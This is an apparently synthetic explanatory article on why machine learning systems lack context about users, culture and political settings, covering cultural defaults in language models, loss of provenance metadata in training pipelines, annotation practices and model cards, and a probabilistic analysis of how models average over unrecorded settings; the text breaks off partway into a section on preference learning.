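# Context-blindness of machine learning systems: missing information about the user, culture and political setting

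## What does it mean for a machine learning system to lack context?

Machine learning systems learn a task from texts, images, or records that people have labeled. These examples seldom come with information about who produced them, where, for whom, or under what political conditions. A system is context-blind when it lacks this information and so tends to give everyone the same answer, even though the right answer to many questions differs from place to place.

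Shwartz (2025), in *AI Language Technologies are Powerful—But Not Without Limits*, describes putting a Hebrew cake recipe through Google Translate for her Canadian partner. The recipe said to preheat the oven to 180 degrees and left out the unit because its intended readers, in Israel, would all assume Celsius. The English translation was correct, but a Canadian used to recipes in Fahrenheit could have baked the cake at 180°F, which is about 82°C. Shwartz points out that human conversation depends on such omissions. People fill the gaps using where and when they are talking, who the other person is, and what the two of them have said before, and language software mostly lacks this information.

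### The basic terms

In her book *Lost in Automatic Translation*, Shwartz uses a spam filter to explain training. The filter's training data are emails that someone has marked as spam or not spam. The program turns each email into numbers, such as how often each word appears, and passes them through layers of multiplication and addition to get a score. Training adjusts the multipliers until the scores match the marks, and the finished set of multipliers is the model. A language model works on the same principle but learns to predict the next words of a text. The user's input is called the prompt.

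Developers then deploy the model, which means they use it on new inputs. The deployment setting is the place, people, institutions and purpose for which it actually runs. Suppose the spam filter learned from a law firm's mail and now runs at a food bank, where the mail has different vocabulary and subjects. Any such difference between the training data and the data in use is called a distribution shift. The problem is worse when the same input calls for a different output in the new setting, which is a kind of distribution shift called a concept shift. For example, an email offering free meals was junk at the law firm but is ordinary business at the food bank. The recipe is another example, because the same "180 degrees" calls for a different setting when the oven dial is different.

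Context means facts about the user, the culture and the political or institutional setting that change the right output but are missing from the input. A cook's shoe size is not context for a recipe, because it does not change the right output. The temperature unit is not context if the recipe says "180°C", because it is already in the input. Facts about the user include where they live, how old they are and why they are asking. Culture covers shared beliefs, values and everyday conventions. Many of the relevant facts depend on the locale, meaning a country or region where particular facts, institutions and conventions hold.

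The political setting includes laws, institutions and conflicts, and it can determine how much harm an error does. In 2017 a Palestinian construction worker in Israel posted a photograph of himself leaning against a bulldozer, with an Arabic phrase he meant as "good morning". Facebook's software translated it as "attack them" in Hebrew, and Israeli police arrested him. Shwartz, who retells the case, suspects that the software confused the phrase with a similar one meaning "slaughter them". The mistake was linguistic, but in a country without such a conflict it would probably have caused some embarrassment and no arrest.

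According to *Cultural Incongruencies in Artificial Intelligence* (Prabhakaran, Qadri and Hutchinson, 2022), culture enters these systems during development, through the data and how developers classify things, and again during use, through what people expect of the system. Problems arise when the culture built into the system differs from that of its users. Collectors tend to store data without provenance metadata (a document's web address, country and date), and such decontextualised data rarely help to reveal the mismatch.

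### Three kinds of failure

Context-blind systems go wrong in three ways, and since the remedies differ it pays to keep them apart.

The simplest way for a model to lack context is never to have learned a local fact. Prabhakaran and colleagues give the example of an image system that fails to detect a woomera, an Australian spear thrower. A model can also know little of a whole language. A low-resource language is one with little digital text or labelled data for training, however many people speak it. Igbo, spoken mainly in southeastern Nigeria, is one example. In 2018 Shwartz set Google Translate to translate from Igbo and typed the letter "i" seventy-six times. It produced a fluent English sentence about the book of the law of Moses. Religious texts exist in many languages, and they probably made up much of the Igbo material available for training.

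A different problem, wrong selection, occurs when the model has learned several local facts but cannot tell which one applies. *Location Not Found* (Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues, 2026) tests for this with LocQA, a set of 44 questions in 12 languages, with correct answers for 49 locales. None of the questions names a country. Asked in Spanish for the national emergency number, one model replied "911", which is right for Mexico but wrong for Spain, where the number is 112. Across 32 models and the eleven languages other than English, half of the responses included the correct answer for the United States. Coincidence would account for 26%, because some countries share the American answer (Indonesia's legal drinking age is also 21). A model's cultural default is the set of conventions it uses when the prompt names no culture, and for most of these models the default leaned American.

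The headline number somewhat overstates the problem. The most common pattern, in 17.5% of responses, was a correct local answer with an unnecessary American one added. In 6.5%, the American answer replaced the local one.

A system can also misapply norms by treating one setting's conventions as if they held everywhere. Shwartz reports that when someone asks a language model why a diner tipped 5%, its answer includes bad service, a tight budget or an arithmetic slip, but omits the possibility that the diner lives in a country where 5% is acceptable. Systems that don't process language can make the same mistake. Prabhakaran and colleagues point to pedestrian detectors that developers trained and tested on Western streets. Such detectors may work badly in a city with different conventions about where people may cross or what a honk means.

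The three failures can look identical from the outside. A chatbot that tells someone in Madrid to dial 911 may lack Spain's emergency number, may lack the fact that the person is in Spain, or may have both and still give the American number. One check is to name the country and ask again. Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025) did this in *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*. When asked in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, OpenAI's GPT-4o answered orange. When asked about pumpkins in Japan, it answered green, which is correct there, so the model had the information but did not use it when the question left out the country.

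They then measured the effect in seven models, comparing English questions that opened with "I live in" a named country against the same questions in the local language with no country given. Models usually scored more than 10 percentage points higher on the English version, and the largest gap was 68 points, for a small multilingual model working in Bengali. But this comparison changes the language as well as the context, and many models are weaker in Bengali than in English. *The Masked Advantage* (2026) separates the two influences for 13 locales and roughly 80 models. After controlling for general proficiency, it found that models nearly always had better access to local knowledge in the local language than in English. Low local-language scores therefore often reflect poor command of the language, and are bad evidence that a model lacks the facts.

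A second experiment by Veselovsky and colleagues avoids the flaw. They kept the question in the local language and put a single local word in front of it, such as the name of a dish or a currency, and most of the gap disappeared. One word cannot teach a model about a country, so the models must already have contained the knowledge but failed to select it.

When Mor-Lan and colleagues repeated their test with the country named in the prompt, some models still gave American answers. Among models that got more than 70% right, the more accurate ones had a larger share of American answers among their remaining errors. The researchers take this as a sign that the American default persists as models improve. They may be right, but because more accurate models make fewer errors, a larger share does not necessarily mean more American answers. It is also possible that a model falls back on the American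 answer for exactly those facts it never learned.

### From MYCIN to the portability trap

Such complaints predate modern machine learning. In the 1970s researchers built MYCIN, an expert system with hand-written rules that advised physicians on bacterial infections of the blood and on meningitis. Within its speciality, it scored about as well as experts. *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (McCarthy, 1984) reports that when someone told MYCIN a patient had cholera bacteria in the intestines, it recommended two weeks of the antibiotic tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely die of cholera long before the course ended.

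McCarthy traced the error to the limits of what MYCIN could represent. It could hold information about bacteria, symptoms, tests and antibiotics, but not about doctors, hospitals, illness or death. He called such systems brittle because they were hard to extend beyond what their designers had in mind and usually unable to detect their own limits. MYCIN could still be useful, he noted, because a physician would know that the diarrhoea needed treatment and would look elsewhere for how to treat it. Using the system safely therefore depended on the user having the context it lacked.

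McCarthy attributed the problem to missing knowledge, and a natural response was to add more rules and facts. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought this would not work. *The Context Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, in Communications of the ACM, revisits his argument that even experts who can state their rules cannot state how they tell when a rule is relevant. Today's language models have far more facts available than MYCIN had, but their selection problem is close to the one Dreyfus described.

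By 2019 the worry had moved from what a program contains to where people use it. *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) describes the "portability trap" as one of the errors made in efforts to make algorithmic decisions fair. A designer makes this error by reusing a solution built for one social setting in another, where it may mislead or do harm. Computer science encourages this because programmers value code that works anywhere. The same routine for sorting cases into two classes can predict who will reoffend, who will default on a loan and who will make a bad employee. Yet even two court districts may have such different ideas of fairness that a system built for one does not work well in the other.

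Selbst and colleagues consider the statistical methods for adapting a model to a distribution shift too narrow to handle a change of setting. These methods represent a new setting as a change in the statistical relation between inputs and labels, but much of what matters in a courtroom is in neither. For example, a tool that scores defendants' risk may come with a guarantee about racial disparity that assumes judges follow the scores. If a judge follows them only sometimes, or departs from them more often for one group, the guarantee may no longer hold, even though the defendants are the same.

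Their most instructive example, which doesn't involve computers, is the anthropologist Madeleine Akrich's study of light bulbs and generators that engineers had developed in France for use in West Africa, where the equipment failed. The engineers had considered part of the context by allowing for different electrical sockets, but they had not considered how villagers might share a generator or how people there metered and paid for electricity.

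### Can anyone write context down?

The engineers' list of what would differ was too short. Paul Dourish, a computer scientist at the University of California, Irvine, argued that the problem is the idea of a list itself. *What We Talk About When We Talk About Context* (Dourish, 2004) is about devices that sense their surroundings and adjust to them, but its argument applies to any system that takes in context as data.

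He called the engineers' usual view representational. On this view, context is information that software can store like any other. Designers can decide in advance what counts as context for a given application, and this stays the same from one occasion to the next. Context is also separate from the activity it surrounds, as a room is separate from the conversation that happens in it.

Dourish rejected all of this in favour of what he called an interactional view, in which context is "something that people do". He argued that nothing is context in itself. A fact becomes relevant to a particular activity, for the people engaged in it, and can stop being relevant a minute later. For example, when two people are talking, their location is background until one of them says that the place is too public and they should move, which makes it the topic of conversation. Nobody could have fixed the location's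 importance beforehand, because it arose from the conversation.

If he is right, context supplied as data will always be incomplete. With a field for the reader's country, the recipe translator can convert 180°C to 356°F for Canada, but a Canadian cook may own an imported oven with a Celsius dial, and the system would then need another field. A system can just as easily make the opposite error and let a recorded fact influence answers to which it is irrelevant. Veselovsky and colleagues found some evidence of this when they added the user's country to requests for short stories and the stories became slightly more alike and more stereotyped. Prabhakaran and colleagues similarly doubt that developers can encode culture as a static variable, because they think it keeps changing as people pass it on.

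Engineers can reasonably reply that their standard definition of context is broad enough to include nearly anything Dourish could mention. Anind Dey proposed it in 2001, and *Context Engineering 2.0* (2025) still treats it as a cornerstone. It counts as context any information that helps to characterise the situation of a person, place or object relevant to the interaction. A companion definition, quoted in *On defining and modeling context-awareness* (2026), makes relevance depend on the user's task, which is consistent with part of Dourish's argument. Engineers can also improve a system by modelling some of its context, even if they can't list all of it. Selbst and colleagues, who are critical of abstraction, advise designers to include at least one social element in what they model, such as an institution or a likely human reaction, because even one gives better results and keeps the problem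 manageable.

Dourish wanted systems that show users what the software is doing and let them rearrange it, because he believed that users decide what a technology means. *Mixed-Initiative Context* (2026) applies a similar idea to chatbots. The material that builds up over a conversation shapes every later answer, but users have little access to it, so the paper proposes letting them add, remove, isolate and reorganise pieces of it directly.

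How much the objection matters depends on the question. Oven scales, emergency numbers and drinking ages are stable facts that vary by place in known ways, so a short list is mostly enough for questions about them. A list helps much less when people disagree about which facts are relevant, as they do over what counts as an insult or a fair sentence for a crime. In such cases a system would probably do better to ask the user than to consult a stored field.

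## Why do training data not record who is speaking, where and to whom?

Knowing the country and date would settle many of the questions that a context-blind model gets wrong. Web pages usually come with clues to both, but developers lose or delete most of them when turning pages into training text. Other context was never on the page, and some of it doesn't exist until after training ends.

### From web page to training batch

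A county health office in Kenya might post a notice in Swahili, with some English mixed in, telling patients that a clinic visit now costs 500 shillings. Local readers know which clinic this is, which country's shillings it charges, and what date "now" refers to. A stranger might not, and could mistake the currency, because Tanzania also has Swahili speakers and a shilling, worth roughly a twentieth of Kenya's.

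The notice first enters a crawl, a copy of part of the web that a program makes by following links. Many developers start from the archives of Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation. Its April 2026 archive has 2.19 billion entries, and according to Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, the index includes each page's address, language and time of collection. The crawl therefore keeps a good deal of provenance metadata, but with gaps. The time of collection can be years after the notice was posted, and an address helps locate the source only if it has a country ending, such as .ke for Kenya. In an early-2025 crawl, Common Crawl counted such endings on 42% of addresses. Most of the others had endings like .com, which Common Crawl cannot match to a region.

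Next, software extracts the main text and removes menus, banners and footers, because they repeat on every page of a site. Those parts often contain the name of the county and the office's phone number.

Another program then guesses the language. Common Crawl has added such guesses to its archives since 2018. Shahid, Elswah and Vashistha (2025), in *Think Outside the Data*, interviewed 22 experts who build language tools or detect harmful content, mostly in Tamil, Swahili, Maghrebi Arabic and Quechua. Some said that collection tools often mistook mixed-language posts for English because they used the Latin alphabet. The notice could therefore be labelled as English. Even the correct label, "Swahili", would not show whether it came from Kenya or Tanzania.

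A quality filter then scores the page and may discard it. If the page passes, deduplication removes repeated text. If a Tanzanian clinic had posted the same paragraph of health advice, normally only one copy would remain, and the evidence that people in both countries used it would be lost.

Developers also decide how much of each language to include. For *Apertus* (2025), an open language model from Switzerland, they kept the best-scoring 10% or 33% of documents in 20 major languages and randomly sampled documents in all other languages, including Swahili.

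Finally, software splits the text into short pieces called tokens and packs them into batches, where the notice may sit between a Minnesota recipe and a football report. Some datasets still hold the address in a separate field, but training ordinarily uses only the text. The model then receives a sentence about a visit that now costs 500 shillings, without the country or year. Researchers have experimented with leaving the address in.

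A web address can also reveal who controls a publication. Without it, a model can tell a government newspaper from a private blog only by the wording. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) measured how much of FineWeb-2, a public training set of non-English web pages, comes from state media. The share was 17.8% for Uyghur and 8.3% for Turkmen, mostly from state-controlled outlets, compared with 1.0% for Russian and 0.2% for Chinese. Russian and Chinese also have plenty of state media, but they have a great deal of other text as well, which lowers the share. Gaps in the crawl may account for some of the difference, and state funding does not always mean state control. Māori, for example, has a 6.8% share, which comes from independent public broadcasters.

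### Whose text gets in

The economist Daniel Gerszon Mahler writes in the World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?* (August 2026) that English accounts for nearly half of all web addresses. He adds that languages of poorer countries are underrepresented, even when they have hundreds of millions of speakers.

Common Crawl's figure for English is a little lower, at 40.6% of pages in the July 2026 archive, counted by main language, as *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP* (Mortazavi, Salehi and Veisi, 2026) reports. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (Wilson, Mair and colleagues, 2026) compares each language's share of the crawl with its share of the world's speakers. The last column below gives the ratio of the two shares.

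| Language | Share of crawled pages (%) | Share of speakers (%) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 5.6 | 1.5 | 3.7 |
| German | 5.7 | 1.6 | 3.6 |
| English | 42.1 | 18.5 | 2.3 |
| Russian | 6.5 | 3.1 | 2.1 |
| French | 4.4 | 3.8 | 1.2 |
| Spanish | 4.4 | 6.8 | 0.6 |
| Chinese | 5.6 | 14.3 | 0.4 |
| Arabic | 0.7 | 4.1 | 0.2 |

Japanese and German have even more pages per speaker in the crawl than English, and smaller European languages also have many pages for their number of speakers. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) lists Czech with 10 million speakers and 1.15% of the crawl, and Arabic with 370 million speakers and 0.65%. That gives Czech about 65 times as many pages per speaker as Arabic.

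The size of the English lead on the web depends on what one counts. W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026) counts whole websites and finds English on 49.5% of them. OBDILCI's *MECILDI V1 FIRST RUN ON TRANCO SERIES* (2026) counts pages on the million most visited sites, allows for sites that publish in several languages, and gets 22%. OBDILCI, an observatory of linguistic diversity online, had predicted such a result and celebrated it as confirmation, so an independent check would help. The crawl count matters most for training data, because a model cannot learn from a page that nobody collected. But if 22% is closer to the true share, part of the English lead comes from how people collect pages rather than what people publish.

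Language is also a poor stand-in for country, and researchers usually have to guess which countries a dataset covers. *Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?* (2026) describes an attempt to identify the countries in WIT, a large collection of captioned images, by searching captions and metadata for the names of countries, nationalities and cities. The mix of countries changed with the language of the captions.

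Quality filters narrow the selection further. In the classic demonstration, *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) used the published description of the filter for GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, to rebuild it. The filter was a classifier trained to distinguish Wikipedia, books and web pages popular on Reddit from a random sample of Common Crawl. It gave a page a higher score the more the page resembled the first group. The researchers ran the filter on 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high-school newspapers and matched the schools to census data.

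Schools in richer, more urban and better-educated areas scored higher, but each effect was small. With the other factors held constant, scores were one percentage point higher where local home values were twice as high, or where the share of adults with a degree was 17 points higher. These effects add up between a wealthy city and a poor rural county, but all the factors together explained only about 14% of the variation between schools. Topic made a bigger difference, with opinion pieces about Trump and the presidential election scoring 35 points higher than pieces about food.

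They also found that the filter scored opinion pieces 5 points lower if they contained first- or second-person pronouns, such as "I" or "you". These pronouns mark who is speaking and to whom, so the filter penalized the writing most likely to make this clear. Articles from reliable and unreliable news outlets scored about the same, so a high score did not mean that a text was trustworthy.

Practice has varied since. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) names several large datasets built without a quality filter and treats the benefit of such filters as an open question. The Apertus developers used quality scores to filter text in languages with a lot of data but not in those with little, presumably because they had too little to discard any.

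### How labels lose their authors

Some languages have plenty of text but lack labels. Persian, for example, has a collection of 72.9 billion tokens, but Mortazavi and colleagues found few labels for specialist fields and little data for preference learning (training a model on people's choices between pairs of outputs). The labels and ratings that do exist usually come with no information about the people who made them.

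Wilson and colleagues surveyed 134 data workers in Kenya, of whom 120 had labelled data, 33 had checked user preferences, and 51 had worked directly for OpenAI. The most common pay was $200 to $300 a month, against a national average of $540, and 60 respondents saw graphic content every day. The respondents came from a workers' collective's messaging channel and may not be typical. Even so, the working conditions they describe could well affect someone's judgement of what is offensive or helpful, and the finished label does not record those conditions.

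Majority voting removes more information. One expert told Shahid and colleagues about a word that means "I could not recognize you" in one region and "to neglect someone" in others. Suppose five people judge whether a message with this word is hostile, and three of them come from the first region. They vote three to two for "not hostile", and the dataset records only that label, so the entry looks the same as one on which all five agreed. The label would have been "hostile" if three of the five had come from the other regions.

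Personal experience can matter as much as region. A researcher working on Tamil said that gig workers, who are usually men, would rate messages like "you are my sweetheart" as harmless, whereas women who had received such messages recognised them as part of a wider pattern of harassment.

Hidden context is context that influenced the annotators but is missing from the data. *Context and Participation in Machine Learning* (Suresh, 2023) describes heartbeat recordings that look alike but have different labels, because the annotators had additional information that the model does not get. From the recordings alone, the difference in labels looks like an error.

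Written guidelines don't solve this, because the people who write them also have a cultural perspective. Zaghouani (2026), in *Cultural Adaptation in Large Language Models for Political Discourse*, points to Arabic hate-speech data, where label definitions made for one culture led annotators to disagree systematically over texts in different dialects. He also cites fieldwork among Wolof speakers in Senegal, for whom *demokaraasi* has more to do with solidarity and collective security than with choosing between candidates. If a guideline asked for texts that "support democracy", annotators in Dakar and Washington could follow it exactly and still choose different texts.

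### Discarded, unwritten or not yet true

The remedy for missing context depends on how it was lost. Some of it existed but was discarded, such as the clinic notice's address and date, an annotator's country, and the two dissenting votes. Preventing this is mostly a matter of record-keeping. Developers can keep these fields and store individual votes beside the majority label.

Other context was never written down. Speakers of some languages seldom write them, and what text there is may come from outsiders. Quechua has about 8 million speakers, yet researchers told Shahid and colleagues that technology companies rely on old Bible translations and colonial-era texts for it. Local knowledge often goes unwritten because everybody nearby already has it, as with the Israeli recipe that left out "Celsius". And no web page can describe the situation of someone who will consult a chatbot five years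 later. Better record-keeping can't recover any of this context, so someone has to collect it from the people concerned, or the system has to ask its user.

The world also changes after training. A new government or law can make a true sentence false, and a conflict can change what a word means. A Swahili researcher recalled that during the violence around Kenya's 2007–08 election, people used the word *madoadoa* ("spots") to spread hatred. By the 2022 election they had turned to *sipangwi* ("I am not told what to do"), from a popular song. Even a perfectly documented dataset from 2015 could not have recorded that change. A system needs current information when it is used, although a date on older text would show that it might be out of date.

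### Datasheets and model cards

Researchers have designed standard forms for recording this information. In 2018, Emily Bender and Batya Friedman proposed data statements, which describe whose language a dataset contains and who labelled it. Datasheets, which Timnit Gebru and colleagues modelled on the sheets that accompany electronic components, are broader. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists their contents as a dataset's purpose, composition, collection, labelling, suitable and unsuitable uses, and upkeep. The template, reproduced in *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements* (2025), includes a question about who paid for the dataset. A model card describes a finished model's intended use, test results and limitations.

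Nearly every popular model now has a model card, but most cards give little information. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) found cards for 498 of the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) examined 97,940 models on the same site and found that the model-card part of their checklist was 19.5% complete on average. Only 39% of the models named a dataset. Their automatic tool may have missed information in running prose, so the true figures are probably somewhat higher.

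The parts of model cards that developers complete are mostly about engineering. Of the 100 cards that *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined, over 90% covered the model's architecture and evaluation metrics, while several other important items appeared in fewer than half. Dataset cards are fuller than model cards, according to *AdaQE-CG* (2026), but they too have little on privacy or limitations. Datasets often lack even the simplest context. Wilson and colleagues found that only 10.2% of 554,300 datasets on Hugging Face declared a language. Some of those datasets contain no language, but text is the most common type of data on the site.

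Records also get lost as people build on each other's datasets and models. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, traced copyright notices, which common open licences require people to pass on. They found that 27.6% of models trained on a dataset with a complete notice kept that notice, and 5.8% of applications using a model with a complete notice kept the model's. Notes about annotators are voluntary, so they are unlikely to be passed on more often than these legally required notices.

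Large companies also disclose little about their training data. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 of them, and training data was among the topics on which they disclosed least. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Part of the fall may come from changes to the index's questions and list of companies, but some companies had also stopped disclosing information they used to disclose.

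Even a complete card would solve only part of the problem, because it describes a dataset as a whole. It might record that a third of the Swahili pages come from Tanzania, but not which pages, and developers do not normally train the model on the card. The card would help a hospital in Nairobi decide whether to use the model, but it would not help the model identify which country's shillings the notice meant.

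### Why the gaps persist

The experts Shahid and colleagues interviewed put much of the blame on technology companies. Social media platforms hold a lot of context about posts, such as when and often where people wrote them, but outsiders have trouble accessing it. In 2018 and 2019, Twitter's free access covered only the previous two weeks. Meta later shut down CrowdTangle, its tool for studying public posts, and TikTok limited its research access to people in the United States and Europe. A TikTok employee said companies had become cautious after ChatGPT came out because everyone wanted data for their own language models. Money also matters. A former Meta employee said the safety team put the United States first because most revenue came from Western markets, and a Quechua linguist said Google had proposed that their group work for free.

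Many of the interviewees want the data for their own work, and the researchers recruited some of them through other participants, so some agreement among them is to be expected. But the restrictions on access are publicly documented, and company employees gave similar accounts. The interviews can't establish how much better the systems would be if the data were open.

There are also good reasons not to record context. Gururangan and colleagues had too little metadata to study web writers directly, so they used schools and postcodes instead. They warned that tracking writers' characteristics on a large scale would involve invasive surveillance. The European Union's data protection regulation requires organisations to hold no more personal data than they need, and it places especially tight limits on the use of data about ethnic origin, religion or political opinions. A record of where someone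 lives could also endanger them if they criticise a government online.

Privacy justifies leaving out who wrote a page, but not dropping the country and year of a health office's public notice, particularly when the crawler has already stored the web address. The privacy case for annotators falls between these two, but their employers know which country they live in and could publish totals by country without identifying anyone. Commercial secrecy is also avoidable. IBM scored 95 on the transparency index, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The three highest scorers all sell mainly to other businesses, as Wan and colleagues point out, so companies may keep better records when their customers ask for them.

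## What does a model learn when the context is missing from its data?

A language model asked when the school year starts will probably answer September. *MAPLE* (Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos, 2026) uses this question to illustrate how a model can have learned the facts for many countries and still give everyone the dominant answer. Basic probability explains why training leads to this and how much of it better training could remove.

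### An average over settings

Call the question x, the answer y and the country c. The right answer depends on both x and c, but the training data contain only x and y. A language model assigns a probability to each possible continuation of a text, and training penalises it by the logarithm of 1/p, where p is the probability it gave to what actually came next. Over many documents, this penalty (the log loss) is lowest when the model's probabilities match the real frequencies. Without c, the best a model can do is therefore to learn how often each answer follows the question, whichever country the document came from:

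p(y|x) = Σ p(c|x) · p(y|x,c)

The sum runs over all countries. The term p(y|x,c) is the probability of the answer within one country, and p(c|x) is that country's share of the training documents containing the question. The best predictor is an average of the local answers, weighted by these shares. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) give the same formula for language models in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, with a hidden grammar in place of the country.

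Suppose, for illustration, that 70% of the documents that answer the school question come from England, where the year starts in September, 20% from Japan (April) and 10% from Kenya (January). A perfectly trained model gives September a probability of 0.7, April 0.2 and January 0.1. If it always gives the most likely answer, it is right for every user in England and wrong for every user in Japan and Kenya. If it instead draws answers at random in proportion to their probabilities, users in Kenya get the right month one time in ten, but users in England get a wrong month three times in ten. Overall accuracy would then fall from 70% to 54% if users come from the three countries in the same proportions as the documents.

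### What the missing context costs

With logarithms to base 2, the log loss comes out in bits. The perfectly trained model still has an average loss of

0.7 · log₂(1/0.7) + 0.2 · log₂(1/0.2) + 0.1 · log₂(1/0.1) ≈ 1.16 bits

If the model also had the country, it could predict the month with certainty and the loss would be zero, so the missing context is worth about 1.16 bits. In general, the extra loss is the conditional mutual information between answer and context:

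I(Y;C|X) = H(Y|X) − H(Y|X,C)

Here H is the entropy, the uncertainty about the answer that remains once the model has the information listed after the bar. More data of the same kind would measure the 70/20/10 split more precisely, and a larger model would reproduce it more exactly, but neither would reveal which country a particular user is in.

The loss varies widely around the average. It is 0.51 bits for a user in England, 2.32 for a user in Japan and 3.32 for a user in Kenya.

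Balancing the data does not replace information about the country, and in this example it makes that information more valuable. If we collect more Kenyan and Japanese documents until each country has a third of the data, Kenya's loss drops from 3.32 to 1.58 bits, but England's rises from 0.51 to 1.58, and the average goes up. A model that gives a single answer is now right for only a third of its users. Balanced data may still be worth having, because a model needs enough Kenyan text to learn Kenyan facts.

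In *Justification of Logarithmic Loss via the Benefit of Side Information*, Jiao, Courtade and colleagues (2014) give a reason for measuring the loss from missing context as mutual information, in bits. They require that merely re-encoding the thing to be predicted should not increase the benefit of extra information. They prove that when there are at least three possible answers, only mutual information meets this requirement, apart from a constant factor. However, context can provide information without changing the best single answer. If September's probability were 60% in one country and 90% in another, knowing the country would provide some information, but September would be the best single answer in both.

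### Changed inputs and changed answers

A country can also differ from the training data only in what people ask. Kenyan parents might ask about boarding schools more often than English parents do, while the right answer to each question stays the same. Statisticians call this covariate shift. According to *JAWS* (2022), the most common correction is to weight the training examples, so that inputs twice as common in the new setting as in the training data count twice as much. Collecting more examples of the rare inputs also helps.

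The school question is a concept shift, because the same words need different answers in different countries. Weighting by input cannot help, since the input is identical in all three countries. The model needs the country as an input, examples with correct answers from where it will be used, or a user who can tell it where they are. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) calls concept shift the hardest kind of dataset shift, because no method can handle arbitrary changes in the relation between inputs and labels.

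Müller, Kühmichel and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Context-Aware Domain Generalization*, prove when information about the setting is useful. Their example is a program that diagnoses disease from magnetic resonance images, which differ slightly between makes of scanner. Knowing the make can improve the diagnosis only if it adds information about the disease that the program can't get from the image alone, that is, if I(Y;C|X) is above zero. Under a pure covariate shift, the make adds no such information, so including it doesn't help.

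Whether a shift is a concept shift or a covariate shift depends partly on which variables are recorded. If the dates in each country are stable, p(y|x,c) is the same wherever the model runs, and only the mix of countries varies. Recording the country therefore turns a concept shift into a covariate shift, which is much easier to handle. *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) found that changes in the relation between inputs and labels were the most common kind of shift in five tabular datasets. Some of those changes may come from variables that nobody recorded.

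Another approach is to have the system detect that something has changed. Widmer and Kubat took this approach in the 1990s in *Learning in the Presence of Concept Drift and Hidden Contexts*, where they pointed out that "mild weather" means different things in Siberia and Central Africa. Their programs learned from a window of recent examples and dropped the older ones when accuracy fell sharply, so nobody had to name the context. One version also kept old rules in case an earlier context returned. But the programs received the correct answer after each prediction, whereas a chatbot may never be told that it gave a Kenyan parent the wrong month.

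### Can a model work out the context for itself?

The best reply is that real questions usually contain clues to their context. Spelling, language, place names and currencies are all part of x, and they sharpen p(c|x). If someone asks in Japanese about the school year, nearly all the weight falls on Japan, so the average is almost the same as the Japanese answer, and recording the country would add almost no information. Müller and colleagues similarly point out that nobody needs to supply a scanner's make if a program can tell it from the edge of the image. The single local words that Veselovsky and colleagues put in front of their questions seem to have served as clues of this kind.

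Higuchi and colleagues tested how much text a model needs to complete a sentence grammatically. They generated artificial sentences from 32 hidden grammars and trained small language models on them. For some models, half of the training sentences had labels identifying the grammar. For others, none did. All the models then completed sentences without labels. Given one token, the model trained without labels never produced a grammatical sentence. Given five, it succeeded 81% of the time, and longer prompts hardly improved the result.

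The model trained with the fullest labels scored 0% after five tokens and caught up only at about 25, apparently because it had learned less about inferring the grammar from the text. Labels reduced the average prediction loss only when the model also received them during use. Artificial grammars are much simpler than web pages, so the exact lengths mean little for real chatbots. Still, a developer who tags training documents with their country but omits the tag during use may get a model that is worse at picking up clues in short questions.

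A model can also get clues from outside the current input. *Context is Environment* (2023) lets a model use earlier inputs from the same setting. Müller and colleagues similarly use a batch of unlabelled examples, such as other scans from the same hospital, which may reveal the scanner's make when a single image doesn't.

Many clues fail to separate the user's country from the one that dominates the data. Suppose the school question contains a British spelling that appears in 90% of the English and Kenyan documents but 10% of the Japanese ones. Multiplying each country's share by these rates and rescaling gives England 85%, Kenya 12% and Japan 3%. The clue nearly rules out Japan and cuts the remaining uncertainty from 1.16 to 0.71 bits. But England remains seven times as likely as Kenya, so the Kenyan user still gets September as the answer.

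A clue can also make an answer worse. A Japanese family living in England may ask in Japanese when school starts, and a model that relies on the language will answer April. Without that clue it would have said September, which is right for them. Relying on the language makes the model more accurate on average, but the errors now fall on migrants, travellers and anyone else whose language doesn't match where they live. The weights p(c|x) may also be off, because the model learns them from people who publish documents, who may be quite different from the people who ask it questions.

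Finally, even mentioning Nairobi in the question does not help if the training data contained nothing about Kenyan schools, because the model has not learned p(y|x,c) for that context.

A system can still avoid giving wrong answers. A model with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 has enough information to reply that the date depends on the country, or to ask which country the user means. The bound limits how well it can do with a single guess and no further information.

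### Preference learning as a vote

After learning to predict text, most chatbots go through preference learning. Developers fit a scoring program, the reward model, to raters' choices between pairs of answers, then adjust the chatbot to produce answers with high scores. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The missing context here is usually about the raters, and the reward model again averages over it, but in a less obvious way.

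The standard method assumes that each answer a has a score û(a), and that raters choose a over b with probability

σ(û(a) − û(b)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ)

In the Bradley–Terry model, raters are equally likely to prefer either of two answers with equal scores, and the larger the gap between the scores, the more often they prefer the higher-scoring answer. The model has only one score per answer, so it treats disagreement between raters as noise.

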